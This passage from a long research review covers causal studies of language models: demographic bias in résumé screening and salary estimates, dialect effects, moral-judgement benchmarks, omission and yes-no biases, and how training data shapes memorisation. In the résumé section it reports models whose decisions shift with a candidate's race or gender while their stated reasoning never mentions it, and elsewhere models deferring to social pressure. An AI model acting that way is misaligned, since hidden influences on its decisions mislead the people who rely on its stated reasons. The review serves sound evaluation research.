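By contrast, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that five mostly older models all estimated higher salaries for men, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent on average. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, they gave the models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked what each person would earn. The versions differed in names, titles and pronouns, but also in descriptions. For example, a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic".

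Keita and colleagues separated the effect of gendered descriptions from that of names, titles and pronouns, using 300 résumés and four models, each in two recruiter roles. The male descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. Much of the reported gap therefore comes from adjectives that the researchers added. Whether that part counts as gender bias depends on why the descriptions of men and women differ. If references describe equally good men and women in different words, the descriptions carry an earlier bias into the salary.

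The racial comparisons in this audit are harder to interpret. In a check of whether models recognised the intended group, they identified the white versions only 8 per cent of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell.

These audits test models with researchers' own prompts rather than testing the products that employers use. Court cases may provide evidence on deployed systems. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminated.

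### Dialect and the wording of the job

Dialect can signal race, as names can. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues compared how models responded to matched texts in African American English and standard American English, without stating the writer's race. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for the writers of the African American English texts, and instructions to be fair hid this bias on the surface without removing it. Vohra and Ravikiran cite the study as evidence that models respond more favourably when race is stated explicitly than when it is signalled indirectly. An audit that states the applicant's race could therefore miss this bias.

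The models in that study are now obsolete. Dialect, like a name, is also a compound treatment, because it can suggest class, region or informality as well as race. Arcuschin and colleagues searched automatically for influences missing from models' stated reasoning and found that formality of writing, Spanish fluency and English proficiency affected decisions. Some of these could be legitimate criteria for some jobs. An effect of dialect disadvantages the people who use it whatever the cause, but attributing all of it to race would require comparing the dialect with other informal or regional writing.

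The wording of the job advertisement also matters. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models with differently worded advertisements. Words that stress drive and independence lowered the scores of female candidates, with an effect of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means all differences go one way. Wording that hints some people aren't welcome lowered the scores of non-white candidates, with effects of 0.65 to 0.76 on the same scale. However, the main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which real résumés seldom contain. Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of professional biographies is closer to ordinary use. In it, gendered words shifted the odds of "professor" but rarely changed the answer.

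### Realistic hiring prompts

Short prompts can miss a bias that appears in longer ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first confirmed that models showed almost no bias in simple tests when the prompt told them not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all settings, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

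Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the bias, but it persisted when they deleted those statements. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. It remains unclear which feature of the added context produces the bias. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their null result may also not hold when such context is added.

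Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and neither was ever mentioned in its reasoning. This agrees with the later findings of Arcuschin and colleagues. Macar and colleagues' résumé experiment suggests one way that bias can affect a decision without being mentioned, since a candidate's name can change how often the reasoning describes them as overqualified.

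### Stereotypes in reading and judging

Stereotypes can also lead a model to misread a text. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on short stories, each with a multiple-choice question. In one story, a neighbour with post-traumatic stress disorder has to calm down a neighbour with wavy hair, and the question is who reacted violently. The correct answer is the neighbour with wavy hair, which contradicts the stereotype that people with the disorder are violent. In other versions, the story fits the stereotype, or both people have the same social attribute.

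All seven models made the most mistakes when the story contradicted the stereotype and the fewest when it fitted. Zhang and colleagues compared the versions in pairs for each model and five kinds of stereotype, and 85 of the 105 comparisons were significant. Their measure of strength is McNemar's test statistic,

(b − c)² / (b + c)

where b and c count the pairs in which only one or only the other version caused a mistake. This measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. With twice as many questions and the same error rates, it would be twice as large.

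They conclude that social bias causes hallucinations, or output that doesn't match the facts or the source. But they changed whether the story fit a stereotype, not how biased the model was. Stories that contradict stereotypes may also be less common in training text, and unusual text can cause errors for other reasons. In most of the extra mistakes, though, the model chose the person the stereotype suggests, as it would if it relied on the stereotype.

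Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models which people would find a biased statement acceptable. The models often inferred a demographic group without enough support in the text, and these inferences varied with the group the statement targeted. A model can therefore recognise a prejudiced statement and still apply a stereotype when deciding who would agree with it.

### Remedies and their costs

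Deleting names is the simplest remedy, but it leaves other signals in place. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence from nine models that a résumé's prose still reveals demographic identity after details such as names are removed. Karvonen and Marks found that college affiliations can also act as a signal, with models favouring candidates linked to historically Black colleges when résumés were otherwise anonymous.

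Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training data instead. For each training text, developers add a copy with the group changed, for example "she" for "he", and the same correct output. This removes the correlation between group and output that the model could otherwise learn. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, researchers have used generated counterfactuals to try to reduce gender bias. Copies written by language models helped remove misleading correlations in simple tasks, such as judging the tone of a text, but could be poor in harder ones.

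Swapping only the group can also make bias worse. In the red car example, the original data contain a group A driver with a score of 2 for liking red and an equally risky group B driver with a score of 3. Swapping only the groups adds a group B driver with a 2 and a group A driver with a 3, both with the same risk as before. Group membership no longer helps predict risk, so the model learns to rely on colour and overcharges group B. To avoid this, the copy must also change what the group affects, in this case the liking for red, and identifying those effects again requires a causal graph.

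Karvonen and Marks edited activations while the model was running. For race and for gender, they found the direction u in which average activations differ between the two groups, and the midpoint b between the groups along it. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u, and the sum covers the two directions. If the averages for Black and white names are 1 and 3, activations at 1.4 and 2.7 both move to 2, the midpoint. This intervention reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. It also reduced the effect of college links, although the directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways.

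Accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. An exam average could also hide a larger loss of accuracy on specific tasks. For example, a model that can no longer tell men from women may screen résumés more fairly, but it would be a poor choice for medical questions in which the patient's sex affects the diagnosis.

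## What changes a model's moral judgement?

A lender has no good reason to consider an applicant's name, so any effect of the name on a model's lending decision is a fault in the model. In moral dilemmas, it is less clear which facts should matter. Most people would accept that the number of lives at stake can change the right answer and that the order of the options can't. They disagree about other changes, such as replacing a stranger in danger with one's own child. An experiment can measure how much each change affects a model's verdict, but someone has to decide separately whether it should have any effect.

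### Averaging over many stories

Conjoint analysis, a method from survey research, measures the effects of several features at once. Researchers describe cases that differ in all of these features and ask for a decision on each case. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of a feature is the average change in the decision when that feature changes while the others vary:

AMCE = mean answer in cases with the feature − mean answer in cases without it

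Suppose that in every story somebody harms one person to save several. In some stories the victim would have come to harm anyway, and in some the act requires physical force, such as a push. These invented figures are the percentages of people who call the act permissible:

| | Harm inevitable | Harm avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| No physical force | 60% | 40% |
| Physical force | 40% | 10% |

If all four kinds of story are equally common, the AMCE of inevitability is 50 − 25 = 25 points. This is the average of a 20-point effect in stories without force and a 30-point effect in stories with force, so a collection with a larger share of stories with force would give a higher AMCE.

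For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers and collected 25 human answers to each. In 144 of the stories, the question is whether someone or something caused an outcome. In one of these, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is on it, Billy climbs on although he isn't allowed to, and the horse breaks. People tend to name Billy as the cause because he broke a rule. The 144 stories vary in six factors: whether the outcome needed several causes or just one, whether the agent was aware, what kind of norm was involved, whether the event was normal, whether it was an action or an omission, and when it happened.

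In the other 62 stories, the question is whether an act was morally permissible. These vary in five factors:

| Factor | The two versions | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | The harm is a means to the rescue or a side effect | People accept side effects more readily; no model had a clear preference |
| Personal force | The act requires physical force or doesn't | People accept force less readily; only ChatGPT and GPT-4 did the same |
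| Inevitability | The victim would have come to harm anyway or not | ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4 accepted inevitable harm much more readily than other models |
| Beneficiary | The act also saves the agent or only others | People favoured acts that saved the agent; ChatGPT and GPT-4 favoured acts that saved others |
| Point of intervention | The act targets the source of the harm or its potential victims | GPT-4 had no clear preference |

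These models are obsolete, and the best of them did not match people well. Nie and colleagues labelled each story "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" based on people's answers. GPT-4 matched the label for 41.9 per cent of the moral stories. Always answering "ambiguous" would have matched 46.8 per cent, since 29 of the 62 stories had that label.

The effects of single factors are also uncertain, because the stories come from different papers and the factors may occur together. In the invented example, suppose one quarter of the stories with inevitable harm involve force, compared with three quarters of those with avoidable harm. The difference in means is then 55 − 17.5 = 37.5 points, although the judgement of each story is unchanged. Nie and colleagues used this difference in means. Their results show that people and models responded differently to the same stories, but are weaker evidence about which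 feature caused the difference.

An earlier collection, *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), covers cases where people accept breaking a rule. Models at the time were poor at applying rules flexibly to new situations.

### Self-driving cars in many languages

Choosing the features at random avoids this kind of confounding. The Moral Machine website randomised the features of dilemmas in which a self-driving car can spare only one of two groups, and collected about 40 million human answers.

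In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) generated 6,500 such dilemmas and put them to language models in ten languages. The same model often had different preferences in different languages. Llama 3's preferences were especially far from people's, and it even preferred to save fewer lives. This may be because the prompt was ambiguous. It told the models to choose one of two scenarios by number, which could mean choosing whom to save or whom to hit. In one published example, Llama 3's answer meant running over an old man, two executives, a boy and a cat instead of a dog, which is what we would expect if it had interpreted the question the wrong way round.

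In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) avoided this ambiguity by having the model complete a sentence about whom the car "should save". They tested 19 models on 460 dilemmas in 107 languages, varying species, gender, fitness, social status, age and the number of lives. Most models did not match human preferences well, but the match was about equally close in widely and rarely used languages. Google Translate produced the translations, so some differences between languages may come from the wording. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) covers 52 models, of which the commercial ones and the open ones with more than 10 billion parameters came relatively close to human preferences. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain why their results differ.

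The presentation of the options can also affect such results. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) showed that answers can change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. That conclusion is too strong for studies that randomise or balance the order of the options, because a preference for the first option then favours no group. But the preference still shrinks the measured effects. A model that always picks the first option appears perfectly impartial because its AMCE is zero for every feature.

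### A reason to break the rule

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) changes one morally relevant feature of a dilemma at a time. Its dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, contains 302 dilemmas in which following a rule such as "Do not kill" conflicts with preventing harm. In one, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save hostages. GPT-4o generated up to three variations of each dilemma, which either state the benefits of breaking the rule, vividly describe the suffering that breaking it would relieve, or put someone close to the decision-maker in danger, such as by making the hostages "your family".

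Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, with three question formats, both orders of the options and ten repetitions. The shift for a dilemma x and a variation v is

shift = P(break the rule | v(x)) − P(break the rule | x)

and its average over all dilemmas is the AMCE of the variation. Most averages were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. The models responded most to consequences on average, then to emotion and least to relationships. Newer open models tended to shift more than older ones, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to shift less.

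In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the order was reversed, with shifts of 12.2 points for relationships, 10.5 for emotion and 8.3 for consequences. If about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, the difference between 12.2 and 8.3 is about one and a half times its standard error, so the human ranking could be due to chance. The survey is better evidence that people respond to all three variations than that they respond most to relationships.

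Sauter and Schirmer found shifts of about the same size whatever a model's starting point, which suggests that the shifts are not mere instability. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule, and a model that hardly ever breaks a rule has little room to move towards keeping it more often. Instability could therefore shift such a model towards breaking the rule, but it should produce smaller shifts in models that started out keeping to the rule about 50 per cent of the time.

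It is harder to tell whether the models were weighing reasons or following whatever the added text emphasised, because all three variations favour breaking the rule, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes. Adding variations that favour keeping the rule, such as a description of the gang leader's children, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

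A model can also agree with people about the original dilemmas but respond differently to the variations. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the originals, and OpenHermes, a small older model, on only 35 per cent. Yet OpenHermes's shifts in judgement correlated more strongly with people's shifts for consequences (0.52 against 0.40) and emotion (0.61 against 0.50). With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, so these figures are better evidence that the two kinds of agreement can differ than of which model is closer to people.

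### The same story told differently

In ordinary use, people describe their conflicts in their own words. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the posts in 11 ways. Surface edits removed a sentence, or added or changed a trivial detail. Persuasive edits added a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Changes of viewpoint retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon.

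The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed:

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three runs not unanimous) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Surface edit | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Persuasive sentence | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Viewpoint | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |

Surface edits probably have a small effect on most of the models, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they have little effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. The first row counts any disagreement among three runs, whereas the other rows compare one new answer with the usual verdict. For an unedited post, the second method would find only a third to two thirds as many differences as the first.

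The effect of viewpoint is much larger, but part of it may come from the amount of rewriting. Retelling a story in the third person changes words throughout, while a surface edit affects a sentence at most. Yang and colleagues found that flip rates rise with the share of the text that changes, so a full paraphrase from the same viewpoint would be a fairer comparison. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also concede that a new viewpoint can subtly change who seems responsible or what someone seems to have intended, in which case a different verdict may be reasonable.

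Some sentences meant to persuade the models had the opposite effect. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him. Across all posts, such self-justification made the models blame the narrator 1.9 percentage points more often, the opposite of what we would expect if they merely flattered the user.

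The instructions also affected the verdicts. On a sample of 1,200 texts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared asking for the verdict first, asking for the explanation first, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Any two of these protocols gave the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time. In a fourth protocol, the models received only the text, and an automatic classifier sorted their replies. The share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent, and many replies gave practical advice without a verdict.

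The study ranks the protocol as the largest influence on the verdict, but the samples are not comparable. The 1,200 texts include equal numbers of the four verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blame the other party, and these are by far the most stable. Verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault changed 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one side, so a balanced sample will show more changes whatever the experimenter varies. The result without instructions also depends on how free text is classified, and two human annotators agreed on this only 66.1 per cent of the time. They agreed 88.7 per cent of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the fall in blame is more reliable than the exact rates of change.

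### Stance and bias in a yes-or-no answer

A model may favour a yes-or-no answer because of the word "yes" or "no", the word's position among the options, or the verdict it expresses. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these factors by varying each one independently. It tests ten models, some with several reasoning settings, on 20 well-known dilemmas, in each of which one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good.

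The basic comparison uses two questions about the same act, "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". A model that favours the act should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Let p₊ be the probability that it favours the act when "yes" expresses this, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias: b = p₊ − p₋

Suppose p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.3. The stance is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, which is mildly in favour on a scale from −1 to 1. The bias is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, a strong pull towards "yes". The model answers "yes" in 90 per cent of runs when asked whether it approves of the act, and in 70 per cent when asked whether it opposes it. Asking only one of these questions would give a clear but misleading answer.

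To separate the word from its position, Huang also reversed the order of the options. If d₁ is the bias with "yes" listed first and d₂ the bias with "no" first, then

word effect = ½ (d₁ + d₂)

position effect = ½ (d₁ − d₂)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91, the largest bias of any model. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, which implies that d₂ was −0.49. The model favoured the word "no" and the second option, so the two effects added up when "no" came second and partly cancelled out when it came first.

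In a further experiment, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B. Each letter stood for the affirmative answer half the time, and the order varied too. Sonnet 4.5 had almost no preference for either verdict (+0.04), so its bias came from the word and its position. By contrast, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a bias of only −0.08 on yes-or-no questions, but a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict with letters. With a pull of this size, a model with no stance would give the affirmative answer 71 per cent of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The pull also appeared with other pairs of labels.

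Huang says the yes-or-no result hides this pull. Luna may favour the word "no" about as strongly as it favours an affirmative verdict, so the two effects cancel out. But the figures come from different question formats, and some position effects changed direction between formats, so the pull may be weaker when the options are "yes" and "no". Either way, finding no bias with one set of labels does not show that a model is unbiased with another.

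Reasoning helped more in some cases than in others. It removed 0.70 of the 0.91 in Sonnet 4.5. In Luna, it hardly changed the bias on yes-or-no questions but reduced the pull towards affirmative verdicts from 0.42 to 0.22.

These biases matter most when a model is undecided. Huang describes each answer by

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), θ is the model's stance according to numerical ratings, m is its susceptibility to the form of the question, and s is small for a decisive model. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.2. At θ = 0, the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, a bias of 0.46. At θ = 0.8 they are 0.99 and 0.95, a bias of 0.04, although the model is just as susceptible. A small bias can therefore mean that the model is robust or that the test contained no hard questions. The same distinction helps to explain why van Nuenen and Sachdeva found most changes of verdict in posts where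 the models were already inconsistent.

One remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have another model record it. Two recording models from different companies agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers, and the recorded stances correlated well with the numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. However, the main analysis uses 18 famous dilemmas that were probably in the training data, so it shows how much the form of a question can matter, but not how often it matters for unfamiliar problems.

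### Doing nothing

Omission bias is a preference for inaction, whichever outcome inaction leads to. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that this bias is stronger in language models than in people. The study used 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about acting for the common good, and compared four models with 285 people, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a roommate needs help during an important call. A model with this tendency answers "no" both when asked whether it would leave the call and when asked whether it would stay. Cheung and colleagues suggest that the likely source is the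 training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. Somebody who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second.

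| Model | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

In each family, the larger model answered "no" to both versions less often than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so least often of all, but it had the opposite tendency, often choosing to act in both versions.

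Inaction is always the answer "no" in this test, so a bias towards the word "no" can look like a bias towards inaction. Huang's results show that bias towards a word can be very strong. Adding questions in which "yes" means leaving things alone ("Will you let your friend go ahead?") would separate the two. The rates are also higher than they would be for typical dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which a language model gave different answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. Across the eight models, about 30 per cent of the selected pairs got "no" twice, compared with 17 per cent in random samples from the full pool.

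Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering, or to reason step by step, reduced omission bias on average. Asking for a tentative answer and then for arguments against it had the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has chosen inaction, its further reasoning tends to support that choice. The first two prompts made answers more consistent overall but also increased the share of cases in which the model answered "yes" twice, so they partly replaced one bias with another.

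Answering "no" twice can be reasonable. Someone may refuse to intervene in either version because they believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, or that the decision about the deer belongs to the friend. Lee and colleagues decline to treat action or inaction as morally better. The label "bias" fits best when no such principle applies. In another of their examples, a model advises going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled but advises against arranging the same operation for the same patient, even though scheduling doesn't affect whether the patient needs it.

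### When should a verdict change?

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) proposes tests that don't require knowing the right answer. A model's verdict should stay the same when only the wording changes. As the stakes rise, the verdict may change once but should not go back and forth. The model should give the same verdict in repeated runs, and it should never reject an option that everyone affected prefers and everyone in authority permits.

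They tested nine leading models as agents in three invented jobs. In one, the agent detects a chemical leak and can intervene at once, against its instructions, or wait for a manager. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of the story and five levels of harm, from a contained leak to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a school, and ran each combination 100 times. To measure instability, they take the variance of the intervention rate between paraphrases and subtract what chance would produce:

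instability = s² − p(1 − p) / n

For example, if five paraphrases lead to intervention in 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent of 100 runs each, s² is 0.025 and the chance part is 0.4 × 0.6 / 100 = 0.0024. The remaining 0.0226 corresponds to a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between paraphrases.

No model met the conditions in all three jobs. In the worst case, rewording alone moved the rate of a decision by 99 percentage points at the same level of stakes. An agent that unstable cannot be following any sensible rule in that situation. Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to agents built on language models. Three scenarios are too few for such a general claim, and a maximum of 99 points doesn't show how large the typical shift is. Their tests are still useful because they separate clear faults, such as a verdict that depends on a synonym, from matters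 of moral disagreement, such as whether a verdict should change when a school is in danger.

Moral tests need to check sensitivity to relevant changes as well as robustness to irrelevant ones, as Stolfo and colleagues did for arithmetic. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) adds irrelevant details, emotional distractions and unrelated chat histories to moral scenarios. These additions often changed how many morally relevant features the eight models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. According to the paper, a model that gave the same generic list for every story would pass such a test perfectly.

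Social pressure is harder to classify. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) measures how often nine models follow an expert's or a majority's opinion towards the benchmark's answer and away from it. On factual questions, GPT-4o followed such cues 20.9 per cent of the time towards the correct answer and 6.4 per cent of the time away from it. On moral questions the figures were 15.3 and 13.1 per cent, and the other models also showed little difference between the two directions. But without any cue, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3 per cent of the time on average, about as often as guessing. A model with no initial tendency towards the benchmark's answer can't be expected to follow cues towards it more often than cues away from it. The result may therefore reflect the benchmark's moral labels as much as the models' deference.

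### Is agreement with people the right standard?

Many of these studies compare models' judgements with people's, but they interpret agreement differently. Nie and colleagues avoid the word "accuracy" because more agreement is not necessarily better. For instance, people favoured acts that also saved the person acting, but a model has no life to save. Jin and colleagues treat the Moral Machine answers as a record of what people prefer, not a guide to what a self-driving car should do. If respondents would rather save an executive than a homeless person, a model that agreed with them would reproduce their prejudice.

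Human answers are the right standard for a model that has to predict what people will think or stand in for them in a survey. When a model gives advice, a departure from human answers is a reason to check its judgement. If a fact changes nearly everyone's judgement but not the model's, the model may have missed something, but the people could also be wrong. Where people are divided, as on nearly half of the moral stories in *MoCa*, there is no single human answer to match.

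The same problem arises when developers try to remove human biases. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that deciding which biases to remove is an ethical choice, because many mental shortcuts work well in ordinary life. This argument is fair for omission bias, which can reflect reasonable caution, but not for a preference for whichever option comes second.

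In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose judging how well a model reasons about a dilemma instead of whether its verdict matches the human one. Two models can then reach different verdicts and both do well. But a model's stated reasons can omit what changed its answer, as the experiments with hints and résumés showed. A model could give an excellent argument for intervening in the chemical leak and an equally good one for waiting, depending on which synonym the prompt uses. Grading the arguments one at a time would not reveal this, so the model has to be tested on several versions of the same dilemma.

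## How does training data affect what a model learns and how it generalises?

Most of the experiments described so far start with a trained model and change its input or output. They can show that a name or a synonym affects the model's decisions, but not how the model came to respond that way. To find that out, researchers need to know how it would respond if it had been trained on different data. The direct way to test this is to change the data and train the model again.

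Retraining a large model on altered data usually costs too much. Training is partly random, so each possible cause needs several runs. Testing ten causes with three runs each takes 30 runs, plus a few on the original data for comparison. The runs also give an average effect across models of the same design, not the effect on a particular model, which is what an author needs if she suspects that a chatbot has memorised her book. Researchers therefore use natural experiments, in which ordinary training happened to treat similar texts or words differently.

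### Words that appear together

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, asked whether models answer factual questions from the fact itself or from words that often appear together. If Barack Obama's name appears most often with "Chicago", a model might give Chicago as his birthplace. They tested 32 BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa models, which are older networks that fill a gap in a sentence, and counted words in the models' training text.

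They drew a causal graph linking facts, word counts, phrasing and the model's answer. According to this graph, measuring the effect of being a subject's most frequent companion requires adjusting for how often the two words appear together. This is the adjustment formula from the loan example:

P(answer | do(top)) = Σ꜀ P(answer | top, c) P(c)

Here "answer" means that the model gives a particular word, "top" is 1 if that word is the one that appears most often with the subject and 0 otherwise, and c is the count, grouped into five ranges. The effect is the difference between top = 1 and top = 0. Elazar and colleagues compared each top word with the runner-up for the same subject and sentence. For instance, the browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. Elazar and colleagues also included sentences for which the familiar answer is wrong, such as "Paris is not the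 capital of ...".

In BERT-base, being the word that appeared most often with the subject made a word 18.5 percentage points more likely to be the model's answer. Being the word that most often completes the phrase, whatever the subject, added 12.4 points, and having the exact sentence in the training text added only 3.0. In a RoBERTa model trained on the same text, the first two effects were 5.8 and 16.6 points, so the same data can affect different networks differently. The first effect also varied by topic. Averaged over 25 versions of BERT, it was 57.6 points for capitals and 1.9 for places of birth.

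The companion effect was close to zero in networks with random weights, so it must come from training. It is less certain that the counts cause it. The highest range covers all counts above 1,000, so the adjustment treats "Paris" with "France" (31,535 sentences) and "Paris" with "Germany" (3,042) as equally frequent. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France, but ignores the word "not", would also answer "France". Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a confounder missing from their graph would bias the estimates, and they leave testing the size of that bias to later work. Their results are good evidence that these models were not sensitive enough to the wording of the question, but weaker evidence that they relied on counts.

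### Memorisation and the order of the texts

A model has memorised a text, in the causal sense, if training on that text made the model better at predicting it. A common test is to give the model the beginning of a text and check whether it can continue word for word. This assumes that the model couldn't do so without training on the text, which is false for predictable text such as a list of the months. Influence functions instead estimate how the model's weights would differ if the text were left out of training, but they rely on mathematical conditions that language models seldom meet.

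Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used the order in which a model reads its training data. Developers shuffle the texts, feed them to the model in batches and save copies of the model along the way. Each batch therefore has a "before" and an "after". Comparing the two is not enough, because the model also gets better at predicting texts it never reads. The difference-in-differences method subtracts this general improvement:

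effect = [Y(batch, after) − Y(batch, before)] − [Y(held-out, after) − Y(held-out, before)]

Y is the average log-probability the model gives to the texts, and the held-out texts are ones it never trains on. Here are some invented values:

| | Before the batch | Just after | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the batch | −310 | −290 | −285 |
| Held-out texts | −300 | −295 | −280 |

Just after training on the batch, the model's scores have improved by 20 on the batch's texts and by 5 on the held-out texts, so the effect is 15. Much later, the improvements are 25 and 20, and the effect has fallen to 5. Because this batch was harder from the start, a simple comparison of the two rows at that point would give −5, wrongly suggesting that training on the texts had made the model worse at predicting them.

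The method assumes that if the model had not been trained on the batch, it would have improved as much on those texts as on the held-out ones (parallel trends). It also assumes that a text has no effect before the model is trained on it (no anticipation). Shuffling the data makes the first assumption plausible. A duplicate earlier in the data would violate the second, so the researchers chose models trained on data without duplicates.

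Among these eight Pythia models, which had 70 million to 12 billion weights, larger models memorised more, and for longer. The smallest had no lasting memorisation. On average, a batch's effect stopped fading after about 25,000 training steps. At the end of the first pass through the data, many batches no longer had a significant effect, and the most recent ones had the largest. The pattern in the 12-billion-weight model could be predicted from a model with 410 million weights.

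Lesci and colleagues suggest training early on texts that a model should learn from but not memorise. However, an earlier study of the same models found that the order of the training data made no difference to memorisation. Both results could be right, since a text can become slightly more probable without the model being able to reproduce it. Reproduction probably matters more in a copyright dispute than a small increase in probability.

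They also conclude that the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, partly determines memorisation. This conclusion is less secure because the models all followed the same kind of schedule. The rate fell as training proceeded, so its effect can't be separated from that of the stage of training. Training one of the small models with a different schedule would test the conclusion with fairly little compute.

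### The vocabulary cut-off

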